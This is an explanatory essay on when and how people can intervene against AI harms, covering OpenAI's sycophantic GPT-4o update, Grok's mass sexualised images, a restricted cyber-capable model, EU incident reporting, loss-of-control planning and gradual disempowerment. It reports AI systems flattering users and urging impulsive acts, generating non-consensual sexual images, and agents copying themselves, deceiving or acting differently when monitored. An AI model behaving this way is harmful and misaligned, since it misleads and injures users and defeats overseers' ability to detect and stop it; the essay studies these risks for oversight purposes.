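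In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, partly to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answer that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that each change had looked useful on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) in check.

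OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The automated tests of skills and behaviour generally had good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the danger for some time.

OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model before release. Some said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good test results and satisfied users, and chose to release the update.

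The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because users' approval had helped train the model to flatter and then counted in favour of releasing it. Users who enjoy flattery will approve of it both times. The experts' doubts were more valuable because they came from a different source. Gogoll describes a similar problem in software companies, where a concern reaches the people in charge but is given too little weight to change the decision.

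The rest happened within a week:

- **Thursday 24 April.** OpenAI began to release the update, and finished the next day.
- **Friday to Sunday.** Staff watched early use, users' feedback and internal signals. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.
- **Sunday night.** OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm.
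- **Monday 28 April.** OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

The first remedy came about three days after the release began, and the full one after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare effect could have reached many people in those few days. OpenAI's accounts do not include the number of people who acted on the model's advice, and restoring the old version could not undo what they had done.

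OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them exactly and user tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give its experts' impressions more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future and explain their known limitations.

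The first account also contained a promise to give users more control, including a choice of personalities. This would let each user intervene, but someone harmed by flattery may choose the flattering personality.

The case supports both the argument that ignorance weakens control and the reply that people can learn from use. OpenAI knew of the danger in general but failed to recognise it in this update, and users were affected. The company corrected the change quickly once it was obvious, which was partly because it happened all at once. If ten updates had each made the model slightly more flattering, users might never have noticed a difference from week to week, and OpenAI might not have known which version to restore.

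### Grok and a danger people already knew about

In late 2025 the social network X let users ask Grok to edit images posted there. Grok has a public account on X, so anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask it to undress her, and Grok would post the result publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) traced the surge in Grok's image output to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. That is about 340 images a minute, too many for human reviewers to check one by one.

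Estimates of how many images were sexualised vary because the methods differed. *The New York Times* (Conger and colleagues) used AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, most likely showed sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that 65%, or just over three million, sexualised women, men or children. It counted any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear, so its total probably includes some harmless images.

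The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from this that there were more than 23,000 in all. Sampling error alone could put that estimate off by about a fifth either way, so the low end would be about 18,000. By the newspaper's more cautious figures, Grok posted an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, so even a day's delay mattered.

The table shows how the responses followed:

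| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users, which greatly reduces the number of images |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | X says Grok's account will no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation |
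| 26 March | A Dutch court orders X and xAI to stop |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation, which is still open |

X imposed its first limit eight days after the surge began, three days after Ofcom contacted it (Ofcom, 2026) and a day before the regulator's deadline. This timing suggests that official pressure helped, but there was also public outrage, and we can't tell from the dates which mattered more.

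X also announced that it would block such images in places where they are illegal, according to *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a summary by the law firm RPC. But Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions on Grok's public account did not extend to its separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

The District Court of Amsterdam examined whether Grok's safeguards worked. X and xAI said they had added filters, but Offlimits, a Dutch centre for online abuse, showed screenshots of images Grok had made since. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, explains that the companies failed to show that the filters worked. The court did not accept that users alone were to blame because they had typed the requests. It forbade the companies to undress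 Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could still use it this way. The penalty is €100,000 for each day they disobey, up to €10 million.

This was a fast-track case that Offlimits had filed only in February. Full investigations take much longer. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to have internet providers block a site. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision by mid-October 2026. The European Commission announced its case in January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and Vergnolle treated it as still undecided in December.

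Investigations are slow because a company should be able to answer the case against it, but they can have effects before they end. When Ofcom found a separate fault in X's age checks for pornography, X corrected it immediately, without a formal finding. However, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the news agency Reuters found Grok still producing sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

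Courts can block legal intervention. Minnesota passed a law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, against letting users create realistic nude images of identifiable people. xAI sued, and a federal appeals court blocked the law about two months later, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The risk in this case was largely foreseeable. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and Chin and colleagues note that xAI's 2025 safety policy listed malicious use as one of two major categories of AI risk. The EU's Digital Services Act required X to publish yearly risk assessments. Vergnolle found that none of its three reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites reporting that Grok's safety team had only two or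 three people for most of 2025.

The company could therefore easily have learned what it needed to know, but it did not act in time. It also had a reason to hesitate, because traffic was good for business. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. X may have been achieving its own goals while the women in the photographs had no control. They could only ask Grok or X to delete an image that other people might already have copied.

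### Mythos Preview and limits from the start

Anthropic restricted a model before anyone outside the company could misuse it. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was unusually good at finding software flaws and ways to exploit them. Anthropic did not offer it to the public, but gave access to a limited group of companies and other organisations so that they could first find and repair flaws in important software.

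| | Flattering GPT-4o | Grok's image editing | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer knew before release | Flattery was a danger, but no release test measured it | People would probably misuse such a tool | The model could help attackers |
| First effective limit | About three days after release began | Eight days after the surge began | Before release |
| Harm that remained | Decisions based on bad advice | Images that people had seen and copied | Attacks with other models of similar skill |

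A test can show that a model finds serious software flaws, and a flaw is dangerous whoever exploits it, so Anthropic did not have to predict who would attack whom. The delay also gave people time to repair software, which stays repaired when attackers get a similar model. Delaying the release of a flattering chatbot would have no such benefit unless OpenAI used the time to look for flattery.

It is much harder to say how well the restriction worked, because nobody can count attacks that did not happen in the way that researchers could count Grok's images. Restricted access also favours the organisations on the list. A small hospital not on it depends on its software suppliers to make the repairs, and then has to install them. The decision to restrict access was Anthropic's own, and another company with the same test results could have released the model to everyone, subject to the law.

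Access limits also protect only against the uses they cover. In the British cyber test of July 2026, the later model Claude Mythos 5 affected real organisations while official testers were using it with its cyber safeguards switched off.

### Reporting serious incidents

Regulators need to know about an incident before they can act on it, so the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to track serious incidents. Developers must report these incidents and possible remedies without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

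The Act defines a serious incident by its result. It counts if a fault leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds serious breaches of cybersecurity, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems. It sets these deadlines for a first report:

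| Incident | Days after the developer learns that its model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

After first reporting an incident, the developer updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Suspicion is enough to start this process if it is reasonably likely that the model caused the harm.

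These deadlines are short for a regulator, but a popular chatbot can cause widespread harm before they pass. If Grok's images counted as a breach of fundamental rights and xAI learned of them on 31 December, a report on the fifteenth day would have arrived on 15 January. By then, X had announced its second set of limits and Grok had posted millions of images. Reporting is more useful for preventing later incidents, at the same company or another one, than for stopping the current one.

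The definition also covers some harms better than others. The flattering version of GPT-4o came out before the duty began in August 2025, but a similar update might not meet the definition today. It could make millions of people a little more impulsive without causing any traceable death or serious illness. An AI companion that slowly isolates its users could also fall outside it. The developer is also responsible for investigating whether its system caused the harm, and it may prefer not to find a link.

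The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). There seems to be no public count of the serious incidents that developers have reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether there have been few incidents, few reports or little publicity. Aviation authorities publish their crash investigations so that other airlines can learn from them. The AI Office could likewise publish summaries of reported incidents, with company secrets removed.

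### Preparing for an emergency

Reporting relies on the developer still being able to stop its model. Plans for loss of control also have to cover cases where the developer can't, for example because an AI agent has copied itself to other companies' computers. Such a plan is a control loop that people set up in advance so that they don't have to decide who is in charge while the agent is spreading.

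The plan first needs a way to detect problems. Chin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Tkeshelashvili and co-authors for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, learning the wrong goal, and behavioural drift. Some are easier to monitor than others. A cloud provider can see when an unknown customer suddenly rents a thousand chips, but successful deception may be invisible. Several developers have therefore added related signs to their safety policies, such as whether a model behaves differently when it notices that it is being monitored.

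Suppose an agent is spreading through rented computers, and cutting off the whole data centre would also cut a hospital's access to its records. Someone then has to decide whether to do it. The developer knows the agent best, the data centre's owner controls the power, and perhaps only a public authority is entitled to put the hospital at risk. If the three have never spoken before, they could easily take a day to agree. A drill with a harmless planted program would show how long they take and whether their emergency contact list is up to date.

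*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives three reasons why an off switch may not be enough to contain AI: distributed systems, human dependence and the problem of detection. A program running in ten places keeps running if nine are shut down. A hospital that cannot work without its AI system will be reluctant to turn it off, and nobody will use an off switch if they haven't noticed a problem. The paper also distinguishes the capacity to prevent or interrupt harm from the capacity to recover afterwards, although the same institutions may provide both. Paper records and staff who know how to use them don't stop an AI agent, but they make shutting one down much less disruptive for the hospital.

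Most of this is still only proposed. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the people who ran the exercise at least knew whose agents had escaped. Responding to an agent of unknown origin would be harder. There seems to be no public example of a government using a plan made specifically for loss of control, and an unpractised plan may fail for ordinary reasons, such as an outdated telephone number.

### Does dependence make withdrawal harder?

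People have taken up generative AI quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 and, by OpenAI's count, 1.2 billion in September 2026. Grok had far fewer, an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of 2025, but they were enough to produce the January surge.

These figures measure how widely people use generative AI, but not how much they depend on it. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week could use a cookbook instead. Two cases at OpenAI provide a test of entrenchment because they show what happens when a company withdraws a model.

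OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users who had grown attached to the older model protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

A developer can therefore withdraw a single version, even one that people love. But 0.1% of the service's users is still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them described losing the model as losing a friend. The difficulty was more emotional than practical, since GPT-5 could do almost any task that GPT-4o could. Attachment to a chatbot can form without any infrastructure, unlike dependence on the large technologies that Collingridge studied.

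The protests also complicate the lesson of April 2025. GPT-4o's admirers valued its warmth, and removing a warm model for safety may hurt the users the developer wants to protect. Some might eventually be better off, but nobody has measured this well enough to be sure. Withdrawing a model gradually, with notice and help for people who rely on it, would at least reduce the shock.

Withdrawing chatbots altogether would be much harder. Italy's data protection authority brought about a suspension of ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023, when the product was only a few months old and few offices had reorganised their work around it. In its longer account of the flattering update, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year earlier. A government that suspended ChatGPT today would also interrupt customer service,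 schoolwork and medical questions, and most users would probably move quickly to another chatbot.

Entrenchment is weak for a single version, moderate for one company's product, and strong for the technology as a whole. The slowest harms would also appear at the level of the whole technology.

### Harms with no single off switch

Kulveit and co-authors discuss harms of this kind in their argument about gradual disempowerment. In Chin and colleagues' summary of it, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

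According to this argument, economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, people lose some bargaining power, even if they keep their legal rights.

Suppose a government raises 100 in tax, 60 from wages and 40 from profits. If AI halves the tax from wages and doubles the tax from profits, the government collects 110. But wages now supply only 27% of its revenue, so a general strike worries it much less and a complaint from an AI company worries it more. Voters could correct this with a new law, but Kulveit and co-authors argue that AI may weaken this check too, because companies with more money can influence politics, and AI-made news and entertainment can influence what voters want.

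None of the nine intervention points fits this problem well, because there is no faulty version to roll back and no single company whose withdrawal would restore people's bargaining power. Kulveit and co-authors propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening human influence. This work would fall to legislatures and other institutions and take many years.

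Some critics of the gradual disempowerment argument doubt that each step leads to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the argument seriously but divides it into three claims: people transfer important authority to AI systems, their own agency erodes, and they lose any realistic way to recover it. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the third. People have long delegated their savings to fund managers and their safety to pilots, and they can still change the rules for both.

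Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI adoption will be slow also suggests that people could still intervene after release. If organisations take decades to reorganise around AI, people have decades to notice problems through elections and lawsuits. This is reassuring only if they can still respond during that time.

Another objection is that reliable AI systems would help people defend their interests. A citizen could ask her own system to read a thousand pages of regulations and explain who gains. That could make ordinary people more powerful. But it would help her less if a company with far more computing power used the same technology to lobby for those regulations. Knowing who gains also does not by itself give her influence over the result.

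Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee a more sceptical view, that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Nobody has ever controlled the world economy, but people have controlled particular things, such as whether their town has a hospital or their employer pays overtime, and they can lose control of those one at a time.

Gradual disempowerment is a plausible mechanism, but present evidence does not establish it as a trend. Researchers could make the disagreement easier to settle by measuring whether people can still take decisions back from AI. A city could have its housing office work without AI for a week each year and record how many letters go out, how many deadlines are wrong and how many staff remember the rules. If the results got worse every year, the city would have a warning while it could still hire and train people. It could also track how often officials overruled the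 model on policy and whether those decisions remained in force.
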